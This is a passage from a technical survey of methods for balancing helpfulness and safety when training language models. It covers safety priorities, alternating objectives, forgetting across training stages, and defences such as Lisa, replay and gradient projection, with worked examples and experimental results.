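A limit stops rewarding extra safety once the model reaches $b$. A strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, ranks models by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties. With the raw scores, it always selects $C$, because any gain in safety outweighs any loss of helpfulness. It works better with the pass-or-fail safety score, because $B$ and $C$ then tie on safety, so it selects $B$, which is more helpful.

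*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats strict priority as an infinitely large penalty. Let $u = 1$ for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let $M$ be the penalty. The best policy then follows the usual formula for a KL-penalized reward, with $r_1 - Mu$ as the reward. As $M$ grows, the probability of every unsafe response goes to zero, and the relative probabilities of the safe responses depend on their helpfulness. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, the limiting policy gives $B$ 92% of the time and $C$ 8%.

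A very large $M$ makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues edit the preference data instead. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels so that the safe one is preferred. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. They can then train with a moderate $M$. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than earlier methods on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

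The edits make the method depend heavily on the safety labels. If an annotator wrongly marks a helpful answer as unsafe, the swap teaches the model to avoid it, which could increase over-refusal. The method also drops pairs with two unsafe responses, so the model does not learn from them to prefer a mildly harmful answer to a catastrophic one.

### Rare failures and faulty cost models

Most of these methods limit the average cost, so they share the weakness of averages described earlier. Even the threshold of $-3$ from the later rounds of Safe RLHF allows one response in ten to have a cost of $+6$ if the other nine have a cost of $-4$.

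*Saute RL* measured this problem with a simulated car. With a damped multiplier, the average safety cost was 13.7 per episode, but the worst 1% of episodes had a safety cost of 83 or more. The paper's own method, which aims to respect the limit in almost every episode, cut the average to 0.22 and kept the safety cost at zero in at least 99% of episodes. Its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the damped multiplier.

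Researchers have begun to replace the limit on average cost for language models too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that do this. HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A limit on a learned cost is also only as reliable as the cost model. In tests, the cost models that Dai and colleagues trained for the three rounds correctly identified the more harmful of two responses 74% to 76% of the time, and correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 85% to 96% of the time. Training can favour harmful responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true shortfall in safety is at most proportional to the safety model's error. But they measure that error on the reference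 model's responses, and training moves the policy away from those.

These errors weaken the argument that limits make developers accountable. No one can tell from a threshold of $-3$ on a learned cost how many responses will be harmful. Dai and colleagues got their figure of 2.45% by having people label the finished model's responses, and developers who train with a fixed weight can do the same.

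## What happens when training alternates between the two objectives?

Weighted sums and safety limits both combine the two objectives into a single score, which every training step optimizes. With alternation, each step optimizes only one objective. The developer chooses the block length, the number of steps on one objective before switching to the other. A block can be a single step or a whole stage of training, and its length largely determines the final model's trade-off between capability and safety.

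Many developers already alternate in very long blocks, one for each objective. They first train a model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then train it on human preferences. The second block usually penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model, but it measures that movement only on the preference prompts, so the model can still forget what it learned from the SFT data.

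### Switching at random on every step

Let $L_h$ and $L_s$ be losses for helpfulness and safety, so lower is better. Suppose that before every step the developer picks $L_h$ with probability $w$ and $L_s$ otherwise. The expected gradient is then

$$w\,\nabla L_h(\theta) + (1-w)\,\nabla L_s(\theta)$$

If each training step uses $L_h$ with probability $w$ and $L_s$ otherwise, the expected gradient is the gradient of the weighted sum $wL_h + (1-w)L_s$. Random switching therefore tends toward the same models as the weighted sum and misses the same ones in non-convex regions of the Pareto front.

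Random switching has the same problem with units. An objective with steeper gradients moves the model further on its turns, so giving each objective half of the steps does not give each half of the influence. But in reinforcement learning with GRPO, alternation partly corrects this. Each step normalizes only one reward, so over many steps the policy is trained on the sum of separately normalized rewards, much as it is with GDPO.

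Alternation matches the weighted sum exactly only for plain gradient steps. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Near a compromise between the objectives, the two gradients cancel in a weighted sum but stay large when applied separately. Adam then takes smaller steps under alternation, so the two methods can move at different speeds even when they give the objectives the same weights.

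### What longer blocks do

The effect of block length is easiest to see with one parameter and two simple losses:

$$L_1 = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$$

$L_1$ is lowest at $\theta = 1$, $L_2$ at $\theta = -1$, and their equally weighted average at $\theta = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step on $L_1$ removes a tenth of the distance to 1, so a block of $K$ steps leaves a fraction $r = 0.9^K$ of it. Steps on $L_2$ shrink the distance to $-1$ at the same rate.

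If the blocks are equally long, $\theta$ settles into a regular swing between $-a$ and $a$. A block on $L_1$ starts at a distance of $1 + a$ from its target and ends at a distance of $1 - a$, so

$$1 - a = r\,(1 + a), \qquad a = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The average of the two losses is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\theta^2$, so at the end of a block it exceeds its minimum by half the square of the swing.

| Block length $K$ | Swing $a$ | Excess average loss |
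|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

When training switches objectives after every step, the model stays close to the compromise. When it switches every 50 steps, the model ends each block almost at the optimum for the latest objective, and its loss on the other is about 1.98, compared with 0.5 at the compromise. The model swings because each block pulls it toward that block's optimum, which is a simpler cause than the one that makes a safety multiplier oscillate.

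With long blocks, the developer also can't set the balance through the share of steps. If $L_1$ gets three steps for every step on $L_2$, $\theta$ moves between 0.42 and 0.58, close to the weighted-sum solution of 0.5 for a weight of 0.75. If $L_1$ gets 150 steps and $L_2$ then gets 50, the share is the same but $\theta$ finishes at $-0.99$, because the second block is long enough to undo the first, however long the first was.

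Random switching is noisier than strict turns because it sometimes picks the same objective for several steps in a row. With equal probabilities, $\theta$ is typically about 0.23 away from the compromise, which is roughly how far it swings with fixed blocks of four or five steps. A developer who wants the weighted-sum solution can get closer to it by taking strict turns or by lowering the learning rate toward the end of training.

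### When the swing disappears

The swing depends almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by the block length. With blocks of 50 steps, the swing is 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 0.25 at 0.01. If the block length is fixed and the learning rate shrinks toward zero slowly enough for training to keep making progress, the swing disappears and the model settles at the compromise.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models fine-tuned on specialized tasks, where a smaller learning rate substantially reduced the loss of general ability. Limiting how much the model can change in each block should help for the same reason. Lisa, a defence against the loss of safety in fine-tuning, does this while alternating between safety data and a user's data.

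Even with long blocks, the swing also disappears if some model is optimal for both objectives, but this can take many blocks. Suppose the model has two parameters, each objective is optimal anywhere along a straight line, and the two lines cross at an angle of 10 degrees. Each long block moves the model from one line to the nearest point on the other, which brings it only about 1.5% closer to the crossing point.

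How much a model forgets should therefore depend on how the objectives are related. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tested this by training models with DPO on one set of preferences after another and measuring performance on all the objectives after every stage. Later training sometimes partly degraded performance on an earlier objective, and sometimes left it stable or improved it. The outcome depended on how the objectives were related, the strength of the preference signal and the order of training.

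### Training whichever objective is further behind

At each step, a developer can train whichever objective has the larger weighted shortfall from its best value, instead of following a schedule. Training on the Chebyshev score works this way, so the rule can settle at compromises that random switching cannot reach.

The limited model described earlier shows how equal turns differ from the Chebyshev rule. The model makes each half of a response detailed with probability $p$. Its most balanced result, (0.4, 0.4) at $p = 0.5$, lies in a non-convex region. As $p$ rises, average helpfulness increases at a rate of $1.6p - 0.2$ and average safety falls at a rate of $1.4 - 1.6p$. At $p = 0.6$, these rates are 0.76 and 0.44, so a helpfulness step raises $p$ by more than a safety step lowers it, and equal turns push the model toward fully detailed responses. But safety is further behind at $p = 0.6$,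 so the Chebyshev rule selects safety for training until $p$ is back near 0.5. If $p$ falls below 0.5, the rule switches to helpfulness.

The rule requires an estimate of the ideal point. It also requires computing both losses before each step, even though the step uses only one of them.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, tested two ways of alternating between objectives on language models. The objectives were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a given answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO). ALRIGHT picks one of the two at random before every step, while MAXRIGHT trains the one with the larger weighted gap between its current loss and its optimum. They compared these methods with sequential training, which completes one objective before starting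 the other, and with Mix, which minimizes a weighted sum of both losses at every step.

They proved that sequential training can fail however long it lasts. Their example has one parameter, one DPO comparison and one SFT answer. After simplification, the losses are

$$f_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta/2 + 5}\big), \qquad f_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

DPO pushes $\theta$ down, but only weakly once $\theta$ is below about $-10$. SFT pushes $\theta$ up, but only weakly once $\theta$ is above about 0. The average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta = -5$. If DPO goes first and the two stages are equally long and long enough, DPO takes $\theta$ below $-10$ and SFT then brings it back above 0. The average loss there is at least 0.27 above its minimum, and longer stages do not close the gap.

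For ALRIGHT, they proved that the expected gap from the best weighted sum after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

if the learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The gap therefore goes to zero with longer training, though slowly. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about seven. They did not prove a convergence result for MAXRIGHT.

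Both theorems assume a simplified language model in which each response to a prompt has a fixed list of features, and only the weights on those features are trained. A softmax turns the weighted features into probabilities. This is like training only the last layer of a network. Both losses are convex in this setting, so a weighted sum can reach every trade-off. The theorems show that ALRIGHT can match a weighted sum and that sequential training may not, but they don't cover training a full network, which also changes its internal features.

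Fernando and colleagues trained adapters on two models, Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B. The SFT data were 24,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the DPO data were 8,000 human preference pairs for Pythia and 6,000 for Llama. They also trained a separate model on each objective to estimate the best achievable value of each loss.

On Pythia, sequential training with DPO first produced models that favoured SFT, even after five passes through the DPO data and only one through the SFT data, as the two-parabola example would predict for long blocks. With SFT first, sequential training did better on DPO, again the objective trained last. ALRIGHT's models were spread more evenly between the two objectives, about as widely as Mix's. MAXRIGHT finished closest to the ideal point at every weight tested.

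The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. In sequential training, SFT came before DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo chose the model's response over the one marked as preferred in the human dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For sequential training, the weight on DPO corresponds to the share of the four passes through the data that used DPO.

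| Method | Win rate, DPO weight 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | MMLU, DPO weight 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Mix | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

All three joint methods had much higher win rates than sequential training. At equal weights, the three differed by less than two percentage points, which fits the theory that random switching and a weighted sum lead to the same solution. The win rates give no clear reason to prefer MAXRIGHT to ALRIGHT.

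The results for general knowledge are weaker. Fernando and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU. But ALRIGHT scored slightly below sequential training at equal weights, and MAXRIGHT scored below it at a DPO weight of 0.25. As the weight on DPO increased, ALRIGHT's score fell by two points and then rose by almost three. There is no obvious reason for a real trade-off to produce that pattern, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

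The large gap in win rates probably has more to do with forgetting SFT than with learning preferences. The sequential models did worst even though they had trained on preferences last and the test prompts came from the same preference dataset. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model gave a few fragments about lures, hooks and perhaps a worm, while the Mix model gave a detailed numbered list. The SFT answers came from GPT-4, and a related model judged the results, so the test may have rewarded models for keeping GPT-4's style.

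The comparison also gave the joint methods an advantage. Their runs stopped when they reached a reference front that Fernando and colleagues had estimated with an earlier ALRIGHT run. The sequential runs had no such stopping rule, so some may have trained for too long.

### The cost of mixing and of checking

Alternation can save computing time as well as reduce forgetting. DPO and SFT use data in different formats, and Mix has to process both at every step. On Llama-3-8B, Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little or no extra time. The stopping rule may have shortened some of the joint runs, so these figures do not measure how long a single step takes.

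To reduce MAXRIGHT's computation, Fernando and colleagues evaluated both losses only every 10 steps in their main experiments. Between these evaluations, the method updates the shortfall of whichever objective it is training and keeps the old value for the other. When they evaluated both losses at every step on Pythia, training stayed near the chosen trade-off but ran slowly. When they did so only every 1,000 steps, training oscillated widely and finished far from the ideal point.

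The two parabolas show how old values can cause this. Suppose the last check happened at $\theta = -0.5$, where the shortfall is 1.125 on $L_1$ and 0.125 on $L_2$. The method trains on $L_1$ until its shortfall drops below 0.125, which happens only after $\theta$ passes 0.5, even though the two shortfalls were equal at 0. The method then switches to $L_2$ and overshoots in the other direction. With a check at every step, it would switch as soon as $\theta$ crossed 0 and settle into the small swing of 0.05.

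### Adapting the turns to several tasks

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT used general human preferences and instruction tuning, and Fernando and colleagues reported no separate safety score. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, tested a similar idea on helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. They first train a specialist model with DPO on each task. They then train a general model, giving priority to the task on which it is furthest behind its specialist. For a training example $z$ from task $i$, they measure the excess loss

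$$\max\{L(\theta, z) - L(\theta_i, z),\; 0\}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the specialist. The goal is to make the largest average excess loss across the tasks as small as possible.

Two methods give more influence to tasks that are behind. One takes equal amounts of data from every task and raises the weight on those that are behind. The other keeps the weights equal and draws more examples from those tasks. Both have a convergence bound of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses. The second needs less computation when the weights would be very uneven, because it processes fewer examples that would barely affect the step.

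The table gives their average benchmark scores for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. "Pooled data" means combining the datasets, so larger ones have more influence. "Equal sampling" means drawing from each task with the same probability.

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 35.1% | 49.4% |
| Equal sampling | 35.5% | 53.2% |
| Adaptive weights | 41.8% | 53.5% |
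| Adaptive sampling | 40.2% | 53.8% |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, most of the gain came from sampling the tasks equally, and adapting the sampling to the model's progress added only 0.6 points. All four methods scored above 99.7% on Toxigen, the harmlessness benchmark, so they differed almost entirely in helpfulness. Toxigen was probably too easy to show whether adaptive sampling improves safety.

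The adaptive methods made a bigger difference for helpfulness and coding. On one of the two coding benchmarks, the model scored 49.9% before training, 36.3% after training with equal sampling, and 51.1% after training with adaptive sampling. But the adaptive methods also stop training on an example once the model matches the specialist on it. This may prevent overfitting, so the gains may not all come from better-timed turns.

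With more than two objectives, a developer can also choose which ones to train together. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, divide tasks into groups and train the groups one after another on each batch of data. Their method regroups the tasks during training, based on a measure of how much a step on one task helps another. The basic measure, which they adapt so that they can track it cheaply, is

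$$1 - \frac{L_k(\text{after a step on task } i)}{L_k(\text{before the step})}$$

A positive value means the step on task $i$ reduced the loss on task $k$. For the two parabolas at $\theta = 0$, a step on $L_1$ raises $L_2$ from 0.5 to 0.605, which gives a value of $-0.21$. The method would tend to put these two tasks in separate groups.

Taking turns on the same batch differs slightly from adding the losses, because the second group computes its gradient after the first has already moved the model. For two losses with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, two steps in turn lead approximately to

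$$\theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_2$. The last term is absent when the losses are added, and it accounts for the swing of 0.05 in the two-parabola example. A small learning rate makes it negligible on any one step.

Jeong and Yoon argue that the order of updates can help in networks that have both shared parameters and separate parameters for each task. When training reaches a group of tasks, that group's own parameters can adjust to shared features that earlier groups have just changed. Jeong and Yoon report better results than earlier multi-task methods on several benchmarks. Their explanation does not apply directly to a language model trained for helpfulness and safety, because such a model usually has no separate parameters for each objective. It would apply more naturally if a developer gave each objective its own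 adapter.

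## Why does later training erode safety, and what prevents it?

Safety training is often one early block in a longer sequence. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it on mathematics or tool use, or lets a customer fine-tune it on company data. If these later blocks contain no safety examples, nothing in them corrects the model when it becomes less safe.

Let $L_s$ be the safety loss and $L_u$ the loss on the later data. One step on $L_u$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the safety loss by about

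$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_s \cdot \nabla L_u$$

The model becomes safer if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and less safe if they conflict. When earlier training has brought $L_s$ close to its minimum, $\nabla L_s$ is near zero and the first steps do little harm. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters move.

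Later training does not always erode safety. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on safe answers, then trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A moderation model judged about 34% of its answers to malicious prompts harmful before the second stage and 34.6% afterwards. When 5% of the second-stage examples were unsafe, the figure rose to 49.1%. Accuracy on the reviews was 95.3% with or without the unsafe examples, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the rise in harmful answers.

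Training on data without unsafe examples can also erode safety. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which training for reasoning made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. The paper adds that a KL penalty gives limited protection, because during a mathematics stage it is applied only to mathematics prompts.

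### When the model loses capability instead

Preference training can erode capability for the same reason. OpenAI faced this problem with InstructGPT, an early RLHF model that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. They mixed gradients from ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF updates, which amounts to maximizing

$$J_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

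where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the extra term. This is a weighted sum of a new objective and an old one. Researchers call the general technique, training on old data alongside new data, replay.

Phan and colleagues saw a similar loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Training it only on mathematics lowered its performance on a perception task by 7%, and it fell behind the original model within about 100 iterations. Replaying general data during the same training raised performance by 2% instead.

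Forgetting is usually milder in widely used models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions. It counted the questions each model answered correctly before a training stage and got wrong afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and after instruction tuning it was highest for culture and general knowledge.

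An average score can hide such losses, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. Similarly, a model could start refusing one kind of dangerous request and stop refusing another while its overall rate of unsafe answers stayed the same.

### Switching between safety data and user data

Huang and colleagues designed Lisa for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Some of that data may be unsafe, and the company cannot easily separate out the unsafe examples. The basic method, bi-state optimization, trains for $K_1$ steps on the company's safety data, then for $K_2$ steps on the customer's data, and repeats. Lisa adds a proximal term, which penalizes the model's weights for moving far from where the previous block of steps ended.

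In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues took 5,000 film-review examples as the customer's data and replaced a tenth of them with unsafe examples. Each cycle had 1,000 steps. The table shows the share of harmful answers for different numbers of safety steps.

| Safety steps per cycle | Harmful answers, plain switching | Harmful answers, Lisa | Review accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.0% | 33.8% | 3.6% |
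| 900 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 94.6% |
| 500 | 46.0% | 37.9% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 48.4% | 40.9% | 95.1% |
| 0 | 51.6% | 32.0% | 86.0% |

With plain switching, using a tenth of the steps for safety removed only 3.2 of the 17.6 points of damage, and using half removed 5.6. The company can remove more by using 90% of the steps for safety, but fine-tuning then takes far more computation for the same amount of training on the customer's data.

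Huang and colleagues attribute the weak protection to excess drift, which they measured as the distance between the parameters at the end of one block and the end of the previous one. Drift was smallest with 900 safety steps per cycle, where the safety loss was also lowest. This drift is the swing that long blocks produce in the two-parabola example. Each cycle ends with user data, so the finished model is at the less safe end of the swing.

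### What the proximal term does

Let $w$ be the parameters at the end of the last user block. Lisa's next two blocks aim for

$$\tilde{w} = \arg\min_v\; L_s(v) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|v - w\|^2, \qquad w_{\mathrm{new}} = \arg\min_v\; L_u(v) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|v - \tilde{w}\|^2$$

A larger $\rho$ keeps each block closer to where the previous one ended.

In the two-parabola example, suppose the safety loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and the user loss at $\theta = -1$. If a safety block starts at $-a$ and finds its exact minimum, it ends at $(1 - \rho a)/(1+\rho)$. The swing is steady when this equals $a$, so

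$$a = \frac{1}{1+2\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$, the swing is 1/3, compared with almost 1 for long blocks without the term, and the safety loss after a user block falls from 1.98 to 0.89. A very large $\rho$ almost removes the swing but slows training. Each pair of blocks removes 75% of the remaining distance to the steady cycle at $\rho = 1$, but only 17% at $\rho = 10$.

Huang and colleagues proved that Lisa settles down if $\rho > L$. The constant $L$, without a subscript, limits how quickly the gradients can change: moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes either gradient by at most $Ld$. The proof tracks the quantity

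$$L_s(\tilde{w}) + L_u(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\tilde{w} - w\|^2$$

Every cycle lowers this quantity by at least $(\rho - L)/2$ times the squared distance that the two end points have moved since the previous cycle. If $\rho > L$, the end points must eventually stop moving, because the losses cannot fall forever. The proof also assumes that each block finds its exact minimum and that the parameters keep returning close to some fixed pair of end points.

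The theorem guarantees a stable cycle but does not determine how wide it is. In the limit, $\nabla L_s(\tilde{w}) + \nabla L_u(w) = 0$. Huang and colleagues describe this as a stationary point of the combined problem, but the two gradients are taken at different points, $\tilde{w}$ and $w$. On the two parabolas, where $L = 1$, the gradients cancel at the ends of the swing for every $\rho$, even though the combined loss is lowest in the middle. The theorem's condition on $\rho$ is also sufficient but not necessary, since the parabolas settle into a steady cycle at smaller values too.

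The experiments are better evidence that the term helps. Huang and colleagues used $\rho = 1$ and 100 safety steps per cycle on five versions of the review data, in which 0% to 30% of the examples were unsafe. Compared with plain switching, Lisa lowered the average share of harmful answers from 46.12% to 39.58% and average accuracy by 0.43 points. The share of harmful answers fell most, by 9.4 points, with 5% unsafe data, and accuracy fell most, by 1.1 points, with 30%.

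Classifying reviews is easy, so results on that task may understate how much Lisa reduces capability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Lisa cut Llama-2-7B's harmful answers from 48.0% to 36.8%, but also cut its accuracy from 23.0% to 17.9%. With Mistral-7B, another open model, harmful answers fell from 43.4% to 36.7% and accuracy rose from 23.4% to 28.0%.

The proximal term seems to protect safety mainly by keeping the model near its aligned starting point. When Huang and colleagues used the term without any safety data, harmful answers averaged 32.5% and review accuracy was 87.0%. The full method, which adds the safety blocks, raised harmful answers to 39.6% and accuracy to 94.8%.

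Small differences in these results may be noise, because ordinary fine-tuning with 10% unsafe data gave 51.6% harmful answers in one comparison and 46.2% in another with apparently identical settings. Lisa was clearly safer in both. Removing unsafe examples before fine-tuning worked about as well as Lisa. When 10% to 100% of the examples were unsafe, filtering followed by ordinary fine-tuning averaged 39.1% harmful answers, Lisa alone 39.9%, and the two together 34.2%. The same moderation model filtered the data and judged the answers, which may have favoured filtering.

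### What developers report about stage order

Developers disagree about how much forgetting separate stages cause. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes merging reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences into one stage of reinforcement learning, which the company says balances performance across tasks and avoids the forgetting common in multi-stage training. The company trained its earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, in stages. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's first stage of reinforcement learning covered only reasoning, and rewards for helpfulness and safety came in the last one. V3.2's good results show that a merged stage can work, but not how much a staged version of the same model would have forgotten.

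In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting even when it is done in separate stages. They trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. Both models scored higher after reinforcement learning than before it on every benchmark for which the paper reports the change. Later stages rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier ones.

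They give several reasons. The policy generates its own training responses, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing and earning rewards. Training rewards good outcomes rather than making the model copy particular text. The rewards also overlap, since less rambling helps with almost every task. Finally, the team separated the prompts for different skills. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage had lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 2%.

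These reasons apply less well to safety. Mathematics prompts don't include dangerous requests, so the model would not practice refusing them or be rewarded for it during that stage. Wang and colleagues also accept that forgetting can occur when two stages have similar prompts but sharply conflicting rewards. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in this way on requests that look dangerous. The preference stage covered harmlessness, but the main benchmarks included no safety test.

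With Nvidia's next model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, still found training in stages highly resistant to forgetting, but some scores fell as the researchers added more complex training tasks. They recovered these losses with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses and learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of a stronger teacher. For each subject, the teacher was the earlier version of the same model that performed best in it.

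SK Telecom trained its A.X K2 model on instruction following, human preferences and tool use together in every stage of reinforcement learning, and added safety in the later stages. The company found that training one capability alone often made the model worse at behaviours missing from that stage, but gives no figures. Adding safety late leaves fewer stages that could erode it. The fine-tuning data had also included safety examples, which made up less than 1% of the total. None of the six categories in the main evaluation measures safety.

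*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment, found much more forgetting than Nemotron-Cascade did. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, web search, online retail and instruction following, in that order. The retail stage cut the model's scores from 23.3% to 6.0% on a mathematics competition and from 45.2% to 14.6% on search questions. The instruction-following stage then raised the search score to 33.5% without training search directly, which suggests that the retail stage had partly suppressed the search skill rather than erased it.

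The type of training may explain part of the disagreement. The retail stage began with supervised fine-tuning, which in these experiments typically changed the parameters three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the order of the two methods also matters. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.5% on mathematics when supervised fine-tuning came first, but only 37.4% when reinforcement learning came first. Reinforcement learning alone had reached 49.4%, so the later fine-tuning undid most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

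This cannot be the whole explanation, because the search stage in *ACLArena* also began with supervised fine-tuning and lowered the mathematics score by only 2.5 points. How well the tasks fit together probably matters too. None of these stage-by-stage results includes a safety score, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models still refuse harmful requests after later training.

### Replaying old data

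Replaying safety data on a random share $q$ of the steps is a form of random switching, so it acts like a weighted sum with weight $q$ on safety. If some model is optimal for both objectives, even a small share pulls training toward it. If the objectives conflict, $q$ sets the compromise. On the two parabolas, replaying safety on a tenth of the steps moves the solution only from $-1$ to $-0.8$. Unsafe user data create this kind of conflict, which may be why replay on a tenth of the steps had so little effect in the Lisa experiment.

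Mixing the data throughout worked somewhat better than switching in long blocks. Huang and colleagues tested Vlguard, a method that adds safety examples to the user's data, with 1,000 safety examples for every 5,000 user examples. Harmful answers averaged 43.3% with Vlguard across the five versions of the review data, compared with 46.1% for plain switching and 48.3% with no safety data. Lisa did better than Vlguard, at 39.6%.

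Phan and colleagues adjust the weight of each replayed objective during training. Their method, RECAP, compares an objective's average loss over a recent window of steps, $\mu$, with its average over the window before, $\tilde{\mu}$. The weight is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}/\mu + i}{T}\right)$$

where $i$ measures how much the loss fluctuates and $T$ is normally 5. Objectives that are still improving or unstable get more weight, while those that have levelled off get less.

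This rule could reduce the weight on safety just as the model is forgetting its safety training. If the loss on replayed safety data doubled from one window to the next, $\tilde{\mu}/\mu$ would be 0.5 and $i$ about 0.24, so the safety objective would get about 5% less weight than an objective with a stable loss. A developer could avoid this by also setting a minimum weight for safety.

*ACLArena* compared several ways to recover lost skills. Its replay method trained a separate specialist for each task, then fine-tuned the final model on the specialists' best responses. The paper also tested distillation from earlier versions of the model and averaging the parameters of those versions. Its own method first fine-tunes on the specialists' responses, then trains separate adapters with reinforcement learning and uses a router to choose between them.

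| Model | Mathematics | Search | Retail | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after each skill's own stage | 25.8% | 45.2% | 34.0% | 84.8% |
| After all four stages | 10.2% | 33.5% | 29.6% | 84.8% |
| With replay | 22.3% | 48.3% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| With distillation | 21.3% | 45.2% | 27.7% | 84.6% |
| With parameter averaging | 14.8% | 39.0% | 11.8% | 74.6% |
| With separate adapters | 21.0% | 49.7% | 32.9% | 85.0% |

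Replay restored performance on mathematics and search but lowered instruction following by 31 points, even though the replayed data covered that skill. Including safety examples in a training mixture may therefore not be enough to preserve safe behaviour, so developers would have to test for it afterwards. Distillation gave a better balance across skills, while averaging parameters did poorly on retail tasks. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

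Replay can also protect capability during a final safety stage. *ACLArena* describes how Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on the filtered outputs of specialist models, then used a short stage of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce over-refusal. Microsoft kept some science and coding data in that stage to preserve reasoning.

### Projecting updates away from safety

With replay, the later data can still push the model in an unsafe direction, and the safety data then have to push it back. Projection removes the conflicting part of the update before it happens. If $g_u$ is the gradient on the later data and $g_s$ the gradient of the safety loss, training uses

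$$g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

The result is at right angles to $g_s$, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. But in a well-aligned model, $g_s$ is close to zero and its direction is unreliable. A developer can instead protect a whole set of directions that matter for safety. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, with length 1 and at right angles to each other, the projected gradient is $g_u - UU^\top g_u$.

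Projection works well if the model has enough freedom to learn the new task in other directions. In the earlier example, two objectives are each optimal along a line, and the lines cross at 10 degrees. Suppose each loss is half the squared distance from its line and the learning rate is 0.1. A model that starts on the safety line and uses projected steps moves along that line, so its safety loss stays at zero. After 50 steps it is about 14% closer to the crossing point, compared with about 1.5% for an ordinary long block. In the two-parabola example there is only one direction, so projection removes the entire update.

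Real networks are harder to protect because the directions that matter for safety can change as the parameters move. Huang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Hsu and colleagues projected fine-tuning updates into a subspace associated with alignment. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the parameters most important for safety did not effectively prevent harm from unsafe data. Freezing is a simple form of projection in which each protected direction is a single parameter. Its failure suggests that a model can learn unsafe behaviour through the parameters that remain free.

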